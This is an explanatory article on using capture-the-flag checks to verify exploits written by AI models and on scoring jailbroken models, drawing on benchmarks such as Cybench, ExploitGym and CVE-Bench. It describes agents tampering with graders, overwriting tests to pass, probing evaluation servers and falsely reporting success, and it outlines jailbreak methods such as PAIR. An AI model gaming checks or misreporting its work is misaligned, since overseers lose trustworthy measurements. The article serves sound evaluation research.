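# Capture-the-flag verification of AI-generated exploits

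## What a flag is and what it is used to check

Capture-the-flag verification tests whether attack code from an AI model works. Testers set up an isolated computer system with a known weakness and hide a secret string of text, the flag, in a place that only a successful attack should reach. If the model, or a program it wrote, returns the right string, the attack counts as successful. A short program compares the strings, so nobody has to decide whether the code looks dangerous. The method comes from hacking competitions that began in the 1990s. Universities, AI companies and government institutes now use it to measure how well language models can attack software.

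### Why reading the code is not enough

To keep their models from helping attackers, developers use safeguards such as training the models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring conversations with content filters. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes filters for three groups of cyber requests: uses that are almost never harmless, such as developing a computer worm; risky uses that can have a legitimate purpose, such as exploit development; and mostly harmless uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities. For generally released models with strong cyber skills, the company plans to block the first group and, in many or most cases, the second. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should block.

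An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a software flaw to produce a concrete effect, such as running unauthorised commands on someone else's machine. Suppose a jailbroken model answers a request for an exploit with two pages of code. One way to score the answer is to ask another language model to rate it, and this rating is called a judge verdict. The judge may well recognise that the code is meant as an attack, but if it only reads the code, it cannot be sure that the attack works. That depends on facts outside the text, such as the exact version of the target program, how the program lays out its memory, and the machine's settings, and one wrong number can leave a convincing exploit with no effect.

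Research on ordinary programming faced a similar problem earlier. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar et al., 2023) describes how evaluators of machine-written code moved from scoring textual similarity to running the code. Similarity scores ignore what a program does when it runs, and they penalize correct solutions that differ in form from the reference answer. Yang and colleagues were not writing about exploits or language models as judges. A good language-model judge assesses code better than a similarity score does, but it still has only the text to go on.

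### Capture-the-flag competitions

Hacking contests between people have long used flag checks to solve the same problem. These contests are called capture the flag (CTF), after the outdoor game in which players hunt for a physical flag. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, dates the contest at the DEF CON hacker conference to 1996, while *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) gives 1993. Universities and companies have since adopted such contests for teaching, staff training and skill evaluation (*AI In Cybersecurity Education*, 2026).

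Capture-the-flag competitions have two main formats. In attack-and-defence, the older format, teams try to take over servers that run vulnerable services, then keep control of them by repairing the flaws before another team exploits them. Organisers award points at regular intervals for the servers each team controls, and typically require the services to stay online so that a team cannot protect a server by shutting them down. In the jeopardy format, now more common, teams solve separate puzzles in roughly any order. Each puzzle consists of downloadable files, a remote server or both, and solving it yields a flag that the team submits for points.

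Flags usually follow a published pattern, often the competition's name followed by some text in braces. This lets solvers recognise a flag and, as Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out in their survey, lets organisers automate the scoring without a judging process. Nobody can realistically guess a long random string, but many organisers prefer a joke or a phrase about the challenge, and a team that has recovered half of a phrase can sometimes guess the rest. Some competitions instead accept the answer to a question, such as which address attacked the server, a practice that Janse van Rensburg and Baker call a frequent source of confusion.

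Most jeopardy puzzles fall into a handful of categories. In web challenges, the solver attacks a website's pages or the database behind them. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the solver exploits flaws in a compiled program on a remote machine. A typical flaw is a buffer overflow, where an input is longer than the space the program has reserved for it. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In cryptography challenges, the solver has to break an encrypted message or a faulty encryption scheme. In forensics challenges, the solver looks for something hidden in a corrupted file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic. A miscellaneous category covers the rest.

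These categories are not equally good evidence that an exploit works. In web and binary exploitation, the flag is normally on a machine that the solver can reach only through the vulnerable service, so retrieving it means breaking in. In forensics, and in much of reverse engineering and cryptography, the solver already has the flag in disguised form, and recovering it shows skill at decoding. Of the 200 tasks that Shao and colleagues assembled, 52 are in cryptography and 51 in reverse engineering, compared with 39 in binary exploitation and 19 in web. Some of the cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks involve attacking a live server, but a single score over all 200 still mixes break-ins with other kinds of puzzles.

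### One web challenge from start to finish

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Stanford University, specifies every task by a description, a set of starter files and an evaluator, which is the program that checks the answer. In one task, the target is a website that requires a username, a password and a one-time code to log in. The description contains an instruction to capture the flag on a named server and a list of the starter files, which are the website's source code. The model can open and run a local copy of these files, but it can reach the copy on the server only over the network. The copies differ only in the flag, which is a dummy in the local copy and the real one on the server.

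The model works on the task as an agent, acting in a loop through tools, here a command line. Zhang and colleagues divide the loop into three steps. In round *t*, the agent uses its memory *m*ₜ to produce a response *r*ₜ that includes an action *a*ₜ, usually a command. The challenge environment, an isolated system containing the vulnerable target, executes the action, moves from state *s*ₜ₋₁ to *s*ₜ and returns an observation *o*ₜ, such as a file's contents or an error message. The response and observation then go into the memory *m*ₜ₊₁ for the next round. In the Cybench agent, this memory holds only the opening instructions and the last three rounds. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations, along with any visible reasoning.

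In a successful trajectory, the agent might read the source code and find a working username and password in one file. In another, it might find that the check on the one-time code doesn't properly verify the input's type, so an input of the wrong type can pass. The agent combines the two findings in a login request to the server, which accepts the login and returns the flag. The agent submits the flag, and the evaluator compares it with the stored answer, recording a 1 for a match and a 0 otherwise. The flag in the local files is a dummy, so submitting it would earn a 0. The evaluator also scans the output of the agent's commands for the real flag.

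The intended exploit is the attack that a challenge was built to measure, here the leaked password combined with the faulty check. A score of 1 is evidence that the agent carried out this exploit only under certain conditions, the most important being that there is no easier way to get the string. A score of 0 doesn't distinguish an agent that found both flaws from one that found neither, so Zhang and colleagues added intermediate questions to their tasks.

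Judge verdicts can also be used in agent tests, since a language model can rate a whole trajectory as well as a piece of code. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, hides flags in simulated systems and sets rules about which actions are in scope. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language model read the trajectories and labelled those in which the tested model had tried to break the rules. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and still treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A flag check has no comparable uncertainty about whether the string matches, but it doesn't show how the agent got the string. To assess the agent's conduct, a person or a model has to read the trajectory.

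### Grading a script or grading an agent

A flag can grade two different things. One is a single exploit script. The tester starts a fresh copy of the target, runs the script against it and looks for the flag in the output. Nothing else touches the target, and anyone with the script can repeat the run. This resembles the situation of a user who gets a piece of code from a jailbroken chatbot and has to make it work. Benchmark builders use the same procedure for quality control. Zhang and colleagues attached a solution script to each Cybench task, and an automated process runs these scripts to confirm that the task can be built and solved.

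The other is an agent working in the environment. It can look around, try something, read the error and try again, so the flag measures the whole effort, including finding the flaw and recovering from mistakes. The difference in results can be very large. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 9.1% of a set of database-query tasks with a single answer and 73.7% when it had up to ten turns and saw the output of each. On a set of command-line tasks the gain was smaller, from 34.0% to 48.5%. These were ordinary programming tasks, and the loop stopped as soon as an answer was correct, which inflates the second figure in each pair. Even so, a model that fails when testers run its first script may succeed as an agent, so a failed script is weak evidence that the model cannot attack the target. The drawback for the tester is that an agent has more ways than a script to come across the flag.

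Some tests let the model explore freely, as an agent does, but require it to produce a working exploit. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview in an isolated system with the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and a collection of known crashes, and asked it to develop an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. JavaScript alone cannot do this, so success requires running code of the attacker's choosing outside the language's normal limits. Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and gave half marks for a controlled crash.

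### The first benchmarks

*Language Agents as Hackers* (2023), from Princeton University, introduced InterCode-CTF, which made the competition format a standard test for language models. It has 100 tasks, collected and verified by hand from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. Each task consists of an instruction, the files needed and a hidden flag. GPT-4 captured 40 of the 100 flags and did badly on problems that needed several steps of investigation. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) repeats the figure of 40 in its review of the field. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) had to exclude some of the tasks as unsolvable. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) still uses the set, to test small language models that fit on a local machine.

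NYU CTF Bench followed in 2024 with harder material. Its 200 challenges come from New York University's annual student competition, from the years 2017 to 2023. Shao and colleagues selected them from 568 after checking by hand that each one could still be set up and solved. The model sees the name, the description and the listed files, but not the field that holds the true flag. Five models each had five attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. GPT-4 did best overall, yet its results by category add up to only ten of the 200 tasks, and the two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, captured no flags. Claude 3 beat the median human team in the 2022 final, with 1,500 points against 1,321, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a single task could be worth 500 points and the same model scored nothing in either round of 2023.

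Cybench, also from 2024, used harder tasks, taking 40 from four professional competitions: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranges from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They report that the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a pass rate (the share of tasks on which the correct flag was submitted) of 17.5%, or seven tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Frontier models have since come close to solving all of Cybench. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 tasks, and it succeeded every time.

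Pass rates from the three benchmarks are not directly comparable, even apart from difficulty, because the benchmarks handle flag submission differently. In the 2026 study with small models, an agent that submits a wrong flag to InterCode-CTF can try another. NYU CTF Bench gives the model a tool for checking candidate flags, while a Cybench run ends when the agent submits a flag.

Safeguards had little effect on the 2024 tests. Shao and colleagues saw no model refuse a challenge on ethical grounds. Zhang and colleagues, whose prompt told the models they were cybersecurity experts assessing a system for vulnerabilities, counted five refusals, all from Claude 3 Opus. The early scores therefore measure skill and provide little evidence of how the same models would have answered a plain request for an attack.

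## How a captured flag shows that an exploit worked

A matching string is evidence of a break-in only if there was no easier way to get it, and that depends on how the tester sets up the challenge environment.

### The check from start to finish

Competition organisers usually write the flag once, when they design the puzzle. In stricter tests, a program generates a new random flag at the start of each run and stores a copy for the checker.

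Next, the tester places the flag behind a security boundary, which is a restriction the system enforces on what can be read or run. The flag might go in a file that only the administrator can open, or in a database table that a website never displays.

The agent gets access only to the target's vulnerable entry point, such as the address of a web service or a program that accepts input from strangers. The agent usually works on a separate machine. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 33 tasks in penetration testing, which uses simulated attacks to check an organisation's security. It gives the agent a workstation with standard attack tools, connected to the target through a private virtual network.

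The agent then attacks within a limit on time or steps. If it finds the flag, it still has to submit it. Gioacchini and colleagues count reading the flag and submitting it as separate milestones, which distinguishes an agent that never reached the flag from one that reached it but didn't submit it.

The checker normally accepts only an exact match, but some tests are more lenient. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang et al., 2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, and accepts a flag with up to five wrong characters because such agents sometimes misread text in an image.

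The tester resets the target to a clean state before the next run because an earlier attack might have left behind a changed password or a copy of the flag. Leftover data has spoiled other kinds of tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe how KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-chip programs, left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where a submitted program could read them. Their checklist for benchmark builders includes clearing all old data before each new task.

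### Four conditions

A captured flag shows that an exploit worked only if the agent cannot guess the flag, obtain it by legitimate means, know it from an earlier run, or access the checker.

If the flag is guessable, some agents pass by luck. The number of these false passes depends on how many guesses the rules allow and can be calculated in advance.

If the agent can reach the flag without an exploit, a capture shows only that the agent found the flag. For example, the flag may be on a page that any visitor can open, or the files given to the agent may include a copy. Repeating the test doesn't average out this error the way it averages out luck, because the same route is open in every run.

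The third condition separates static flags from dynamic ones. A static flag is the same string in every run. Anyone who has solved the challenge can publish the flag, and a model that saw it in training can submit it without touching the target, so a capture may be evidence of memorization. A dynamic flag is generated anew for each run, so an old one is useless. A model may still have memorized how to solve the challenge, but it has to carry out the attack to get the new flag. Dynamic flags are easy to add when the flag is a file on a server, but harder when the puzzle is an encrypted message or a disk image, because the tester has to rebuild the puzzle for each new flag.

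An agent that can reach the checker may be able to read the stored answer or replace it. A pass then shows that the agent controlled the grading, which may take real skill, but it is not evidence that the agent exploited the target. Zhu and colleagues found a flaw of this type in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. By substituting tests that always succeed, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

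### The chance of a lucky guess

If a flag contains *n* random bits, all 2ⁿ possible strings are equally likely, so an agent that submits *k* different guesses has a *k*/2ⁿ chance of finding the flag by luck. For 128 random bits and ten guesses, this chance is about 3 in 10³⁸, and it remains negligible for any realistic number of guesses.

Some challenges ask for a short answer instead, such as a four-digit code. There are 10,000 possible codes, so an agent that tries ten of them has a 0.1% chance of guessing the right one. Over 1,000 such runs, the tester should expect one false pass. Without a limit on submissions, the agent can try every code until one works. A flag that is one word from a list of 10,000 common words is no harder to guess.

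How hard a flag is to guess depends more on its randomness than on its length. Gioacchini and colleagues' sample flag has 16 letters and digits, or about 95 bits of randomness if a program chose each character at random. A joke of the same length used as a flag usually has far fewer bits, and a fixed wrapper around the flag adds none.

With HackWorld's five-character tolerance, each guess at a flag of 16 random letters and digits covers about 3.7 trillion possible flags, which reduces the protection from 95 bits to about 54. That still leaves far too many possibilities for an agent to guess the flag. But if the flag is a six-letter word inside a known wrapper, a single correct letter is enough. Ren and colleagues took their 36 challenges from earlier benchmarks built on competition tasks, where flags are often phrases in a wrapper like this, although most are longer than one word.

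### How far to trust a single capture

Even a test with unguessable flags may let some agents through without an exploit. How much this matters depends on how often exploits work in the first place. Let *E* stand for "the exploit worked" and *F* for "the agent captured the flag". Bayes' rule gives the probability that a captured flag came from a working exploit:

P(*E* | *F*) = P(*F* | *E*) P(*E*) / [P(*F* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*F* | not *E*) P(not *E*)]

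In a hypothetical test, every working exploit yields the flag, so P(*F* | *E*) = 1, and an agent without a working exploit still has a 5% chance of capturing it. If a strong model is run 2,000 times and its exploits work in 30% of runs, it makes 600 genuine captures. Of the other 1,400 runs, 5% also end in a capture, which adds 70. So 600 of the 670 captures, or about 90%, are genuine.

On the same test, a much smaller share of a weak model's captures are genuine. If its exploits work in 5% of runs, it makes 100 genuine captures in 2,000 runs, and the flaw adds false captures in 5% of the other 1,900, or 95 more. Only 100 of its 195 captures, about 51%, are genuine. The flaw raises the strong model's pass rate from 30% to 33.5%, but it almost doubles the weak model's, from 5% to 9.75%.

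The same flaw in a test is therefore more misleading about weak models than about strong ones. This is a problem for testers who want early warning of a dangerous skill, because they are looking for the first few successes of models that mostly fail. For 99% of captures to be genuine, the chance of capture without an exploit could be no higher than about 1 in 1,900 for the weak model and about 1 in 230 for the strong one.

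This comparison assumes that both models have the same 5% chance of finding a shortcut in a failed run, but a model that is better at attacking may also be better at finding shortcuts. The stronger model would have to find one in about 41% of its failed runs before its captures became as unreliable as the weak model's. The comparison also assumes that every working exploit yields the flag, which matters less. If only 80% of them did, the two reliability figures would fall to about 87% and 46%.

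### Placing the flag in ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of careful flag placement. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real flaws that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 are in userspace software (programs and libraries that run outside the operating system's core), 185 are in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and related browsers, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to develop it into an exploit that achieves unauthorised code execution, which the paper defines as running code with privileges that nobody should be able to obtain under the system's security rules. Each environment has a dynamic flag.

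In the userspace tasks, the vulnerable program runs under an account that has almost no rights and cannot read the flag. A small helper program can read the flag, and it runs with administrator rights no matter who starts it. The vulnerable program doesn't start the helper in normal use, but an attacker who has taken control of the program can make it do so. Crashing the program, or reading files with the program's own rights, isn't enough to capture the flag.

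Wang and colleagues had to leave out script interpreters that let scripts run system commands. These programs normally run whatever script they receive, so an agent could start the helper with an ordinary script, and capturing the flag would not show that an exploit worked.

V8 posed a similar problem because it also runs scripts. A script in a browser can't access the computer's files, but the stand-alone version of V8 that developers use for testing has extra functions for reading files and running commands. Wang and colleagues removed these and kept only the few functions that real flaws depend on. As in the userspace tasks, the agent has to make the engine start a privileged helper.

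One of their case studies shows how the boundary works. GPT-5.4 used a V8 flaw to read memory that it should not have been able to read, then tried to open the flag file on the target directly and failed. It obtained the flag only several steps later, once it could run code of its choice inside the engine and start the helper. Several defences of a normal browser were switched off in this run, and the model did not achieve code execution with them on.

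The kernel tasks need a different boundary because the agent is already allowed to run programs on the target. Each connection gets its own virtual machine, and the agent's programs run in a sandbox inside it. The flag is on a separate disk. Linux can give a program administrator status only within a restricted area, called a user namespace, but that status isn't enough to open the disk. The agent has to exploit a kernel flaw to gain privileges beyond the sandbox.

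In all these tasks, the agent's machine is separate from the target. The agent has the source code, the build instructions and the compiled program, so it can build a copy to crash and study repeatedly. The flag is only on the target. The agent can send requests to the target over many rounds and ask a controller to restore it to a clean state, which is useful because failed exploits often crash the target. A filter on the agent's network connection allows software installation and blocks almost everything else, partly to stop agents from searching the web for answers.

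### What the flag is evidence of

What a capture shows depends on where the flag is. If a website's own account can read the flag, a flaw that discloses files is enough to capture it. A flag behind ExploitGym's helper requires code execution, and one on the protected disk requires breaking out of the kernel's restrictions. Some flags require no exploit. Four of the 22 introductory tasks in AutoPenBench consist of discovering a service on the network, so a capture shows that the agent can scan for one. In the benchmark's 11 tasks based on published real-world flaws, the agent can reach the flag only by exploiting the flaw.

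In each case, the flag is evidence that the exploit had a particular effect on the system, such as running code with forbidden privileges, but not of how it achieved that effect. Two agents can submit the same flag after attacking different flaws in the same program, and the checker will give both a score of 1. Wang and colleagues treat flag capture as necessary but not sufficient for success and use a judge agent to check whether the exploit relied on the supplied flaw.

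Some tests collect the exploit itself instead of a string. In *exploitbench eval*, an implementation of another V8 benchmark, the agent studies a security fix, writes an exploit for the flaw and submits the JavaScript to a grader, so the tester can examine the attack code. Isolation matters here too. The supplied settings cut the containers off from the network, and according to the documentation, changing the sandbox changes its guarantees.

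### Checking the state of the system

Many attacks, such as shutting down a website or altering its records, don't involve stealing a secret, so they have no natural place for a flag. A program can still check whether they worked by looking at the state of the system afterwards.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built this way. It has 40 tasks, each based on a critical flaw in a free, open-source web application. The agent passes a task if it achieves any one of eight attack goals. To confirm that each task is possible, the researchers reproduced a working exploit, which typically took five to 24 hours per flaw. One task uses a website built with WordPress, a common publishing system, and its grader checks all eight goals as follows.

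| Attack goal | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Denial of service | Whether the site's front page still responds |
| File access | Whether the agent has uploaded the correct contents of a secret file |
| File creation | Whether a new file exists in a place closed to the site's users |
| Database access | Whether the agent has uploaded the correct contents of a secret table |
| Database modification | Whether the checksum of the table of posts has changed |
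| Administrator login | When the administrator last logged in |
| Privilege escalation | Whether an ordinary user now has administrator rights |
| Outbound request | Whether a forbidden server has received a request from the site |

The checks for file access and database access are effectively flag checks, because the agent has to produce information it could get only from inside the system. The other six test for a change, which lets CVE-Bench cover damage to data and loss of service that a hidden string could not detect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not count an attack that achieves something outside the eight goals.

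A change of state is weaker evidence than a secret, however, because it is more likely to happen by accident than a random 128-bit string is to appear. A database changes for many reasons, and a website can stop responding because it is badly configured, so the tester has to rule out every other cause. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some tasks are deliberately impossible and the grader expects the data to stay unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Running the test with an idle agent is an easy way to catch such errors, and it works for flag tests as well.

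CVE-Bench also doesn't fully separate the agent from the grader, which runs in the same container as the web application so that it can monitor the application continuously. An agent that gains full control of the container might be able to interfere with the grader. The instructions forbid attacks on the grader but can't prevent them. Zhu and colleagues saw agents waste steps analysing the evaluation server despite the ban, though they don't report a successful attack on it.

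### Corrections to the CVE-Bench graders

The first version of CVE-Bench had several graders that accepted attacks that hadn't worked. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe the corrections.

One grader checked for an attack that extracts data from a database through delays. The attacker sends a query that tells the database to pause if a guess about the data is right, then measures how long the answer takes. The grader looked in the database's log for a query containing a pause instruction. But a database can skip part of a query when an earlier part already settles the result, so the instruction could appear in the log without taking effect. Agents passed by including it anywhere in a query. The new version requires the agent to extract data from a particular column, which replaces a check on the system's state with something very close to a flag.

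Another grader was meant to detect whether the agent had made the web application contact a forbidden server. It recorded any visit to that server, and the agent could visit the server itself because it was on the same network. The team became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this purpose, kept succeeding at one of the more complex tasks. The server now accepts connections only from the web application.

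Zhu and colleagues report that success rates fell by up to 32.5% after the first correction and up to 10% after the second. These drops are hard to interpret. The corrections affected nine and three of the 40 tasks (22.5% and 7.5%), so the drops are too large to be percentage points over the whole benchmark if only those tasks changed. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which uses a later version of CVE-Bench, reports an even larger fall in the best result over five attempts, from roughly 57.5% before the first correction to 12.5% after it. The early scores were clearly too high, but it is uncertain by how much.

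Version 2.0 also made smaller repairs, which involve conditions that a flag check depends on too. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and one had let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. The benchmark's code had contained the secrets, so a future model might learn them in training. The containers now generate the secrets at the start of each run from a seed, a number the tester can set. This makes the secrets dynamic instead of static, provided that the tester changes the seed, since the same seed would normally produce the same secrets. Version 2.1.0 then replaced file upload with remote code execution as one of the attack goals.

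*CyberEvolver* identifies a further error in the WordPress tasks. The grader recorded the state of the site at the start and reported success if it later changed. It could take the first record before WordPress had finished setting up its database, and WordPress's own changes then counted as a successful attack. Its fix was to wait until the site had settled before taking the record.

These revisions also make scores from different versions hard to compare. *CVEBench*, an adaptation for AISI's testing software Inspect, was forked from an earlier version of the code, and the original has changed since. A CVE-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the version and any local fixes to the graders.

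## Scoring jailbroken models by flags instead of judge verdicts

Researchers usually score jailbreaks with judge verdicts. They send a model forbidden requests using the jailbreak and report the share of responses that a judge rates as harmful. This share, often called the attack success rate, measures how often the model complied, not whether the resulting code would break into anything. A flag check can test that, but it takes more resources and suits fewer kinds of request.

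### Errors, repeatability and cost

| | Judge verdict | Flag check |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The text of a response or trajectory | The submitted string |
| What a positive result asserts | The output looks harmful, or useful to an attacker | The agent obtained a secret that only the attack should reveal |
| Typical false positive | Convincing code that doesn't work | A flag obtained without an exploit |
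| Typical false negative | Working code that looks harmless or unfinished | A real attack that stops short of the flag |
| Repeatability | The verdict can change with the judge model, its instructions or a second reading | The same string always gets the same result, but the agent's runs vary |
| Main cost | A model call for each response | Building the environment and running the agent |

A judge can give credit to a broken exploit because it may read just like a working one. Language models are trained on a lot of published security writing and can reproduce its style even when they get a memory address wrong. If the judge is instructed to decide whether a response could cause harm, any reader who can't run the exploit will probably answer yes when it is well explained, even if it fails.

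An agent may also falsely claim success, for example by reporting, with plausible details, that it gained administrator access. A judge that reads only the report has nothing to check the claim against. Giving the judge the whole trajectory doesn't always help, because the agent's own script can print a success message whether or not the attack worked, and that message appears among the target's real responses. A flag check rejects the false claim in either case, because an invented flag won't match the stored one.

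A flag check always gives the same result for the same string, so the variation in a flag test comes from the agent. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, ran each of 39 Cybench challenges three times and averaged the results. It allowed three submissions per run and accepted any answer that contained the flag, ignoring case. The original Cybench ends a run at the first submission. Because these rules differ, even a flag test is repeatable only if the tester publishes them. When a judge scores the runs, the verdict can vary too. Two judge agents that reviewed the same 313 ExploitGym runs disagreed on 19 of them.

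Checking a flag with a string comparison costs almost nothing, but running the model beforehand can be expensive. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's runs averaged 70 minutes and about $35 per task, or roughly $31,000 for all 898 tasks. A judge can read a single response for a tiny fraction of the cost of a run, which explains much of its appeal to researchers who want to compare dozens of jailbreaks on hundreds of requests.

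### Judges and execution compared on malicious code

Few published studies compare judge verdicts with execution results on the same malicious code. The most direct comparison, *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gave 182 requests for malicious programs to coding agents built on seven language models. A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether each agent had complied and whether its output was harmful. If the judge found the output harmful, software checked the code's syntax and another agent tried to run it in an isolated container.

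On average, the agents complied with 61% of the requests, and the judge rated the output harmful for 58%. The code was free of syntax errors for 52% and ran to the end without an error for 27%. So more than half of the outputs the judge counted as successful attacks did not run. A harder version of the test gave the agents 180 malicious projects, each spread over several files, and asked them to write the one function missing from each project. The judge rated 75% of these outputs harmful, and 32% ran.

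Saha and colleagues labelled 100 of the outputs themselves and differed from the judge on only three, so unreliable labelling doesn't explain the gap. But both they and the judge were labelling whether the agent had refused and whether the code was harmful in intent or function. Their agreement shows that the judge recognises malicious code about as well as they do. It is much weaker evidence that either can tell whether the code works by reading it.

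The 27% counts programs that started, finished and reported no error, whether or not they would work as attacks. Malware that found nothing to attack in an empty container could pass, while a program that needs a live target or is designed to keep running could fail. The researchers executed only outputs that the judge had rated as harmful, so they couldn't measure how often it dismissed code that would have run.

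*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores with actual flags, though it tested skill, not jailbreaks. The researchers ran seven models on 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The judge, again Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared a summary of each trajectory with a summary of an expert's solution. It scored six qualities, including understanding of the vulnerability, exploitation method and efficiency, and the overall score was the average of the six.

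The two measures ranked some models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 32 flags and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, but the judge gave Pro the higher average score. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Pro's reasoning is more structured. That may be true, but a judge that works from an expert's solution also rewards agents for following that solution closely, so an agent that reaches the flag by an untidy route loses points. Flash's eight extra flags matter more than Pro's higher score for estimating what an attacker could do with each model.

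The judge gave higher overall scores to runs that captured the flag. Most of the difference came from exploitation method, efficiency and adaptability, while scores for reconnaissance and understanding the vulnerability hardly differed between successful and failed runs. Models could apparently describe a flaw about as well when they failed to exploit it as when they succeeded, so a judge that sees only the description would have trouble telling whether the exploit worked.

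### Testing a jailbreak under three conditions

A flag count for a jailbroken model means little without a comparison, because the model might have failed the same challenges anyway. The tester can supply the comparison by running the same tasks under three conditions:

- **Safeguards off.** The model has no content filters and, ideally, no refusal training. Its solves show what it is able to do.
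- **Safeguards on.** The model gets the plain request. Its solves show how much the safeguards block.
- **Safeguards on, plus the jailbreak.** Its solves show what an attacker gets by using the jailbreak.

The target, tools, time limit, number of attempts and checker stay the same throughout. Retained capability is then the number of solves under the jailbreak divided by the number with safeguards off:

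*R* = *S*(jailbreak) / *S*(off)

A solve here is a flag capture with no sign of a prohibited shortcut in the trajectory.

In an invented case with 100 challenges, a model solves 40 with safeguards off. Under the jailbreak, a judge marks 85 responses as compliant, but the model solves only 18 challenges. Retained capability is 18/40, or 45%. A study that used only the judge would report a success rate of 85%, although the jailbroken model has lost more than half its ability to carry out these attacks.

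Making the plain request with safeguards on shows how many of the 18 solved challenges are due to the jailbreak. If the model solves two in that condition, the jailbreak added 16. If it solves 15, the jailbreak added only three, and the more important finding is that the safeguards let most of those attacks through without a jailbreak.

Scoring by flags can also reverse the ranking of two jailbreaks. Suppose a second jailbreak gets 50 compliant responses from the same model, and 20 of them lead to a solve. The judge ranks it well below the first, 50% to 85%. But it is slightly ahead on retained capability, 50% to 45%, because the model solves tasks at its usual rate when it complies.

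With 100 runs per condition, such a small difference could easily be chance. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first jailbreak's 45% is about 28% to 73%. With 1,000 runs per condition and the same proportions, it narrows to between 39% and 52%. The ratio is especially unstable when the model solves very few challenges with safeguards off, so the test needs challenges the model can solve.

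Switching the safeguards off is often the hardest part. A tester can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but the training may change more than the refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of an adversarially fine-tuned version of the company's open-weight model on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges. The training data included the college-level challenges, so OpenAI left that version out of the college-level results. In a three-condition test, training on the test challenges would raise the number of solves with safeguards off and make any jailbreak of the original model look less effective than it is.

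Outside testers of a closed model depend on the developer to remove the filters or provide a version without refusal training. An alternative is to start with a model that freely answers a harmless kind of question and then teach it to refuse. The original model provides the baseline, and nobody has to remove safeguards.

### The jailbreak tax

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with questions that have known answers: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems and a set of harder competition problems. The researchers gave some models a standing instruction to refuse the topic and gave others extra training to refuse it. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were correct.

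For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing refusals. They reworded math problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking while keeping the numbers and answers the same, and the model refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Because the rewording itself might make a problem harder, they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model could solve.

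Their jailbreak tax is the proportion of accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

Tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

*B* is the original model's accuracy, and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse. Because the tax ignores refused questions, it differs from retained capability, which counts a refusal as a failure. If *c* is the share of questions that the model answers under the jailbreak, the two are related as follows:

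*R* = *c* × (1 − Tax)

In the invented case, *c* is 85% and *J* is 18/85, or about 21%, against a baseline of 40%. The tax is therefore 47%, and multiplying 85% by the remaining 53% gives the same 45% as before. If refusals fall evenly on easy and hard challenges, the model would have solved 34 of the 85 at its baseline rate. So of the 22 lost solves, refusals account for about six and poorer work for 16.

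The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. One called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Another, which fills the prompt with examples of answered questions, reduced accuracy only slightly. When Nikolić and colleagues overrode the instruction to refuse with a contrary instruction, the model lost no accuracy, so the losses under other jailbreaks came from the jailbreaks and not from the instruction to refuse. On the reworded problems, two of the jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

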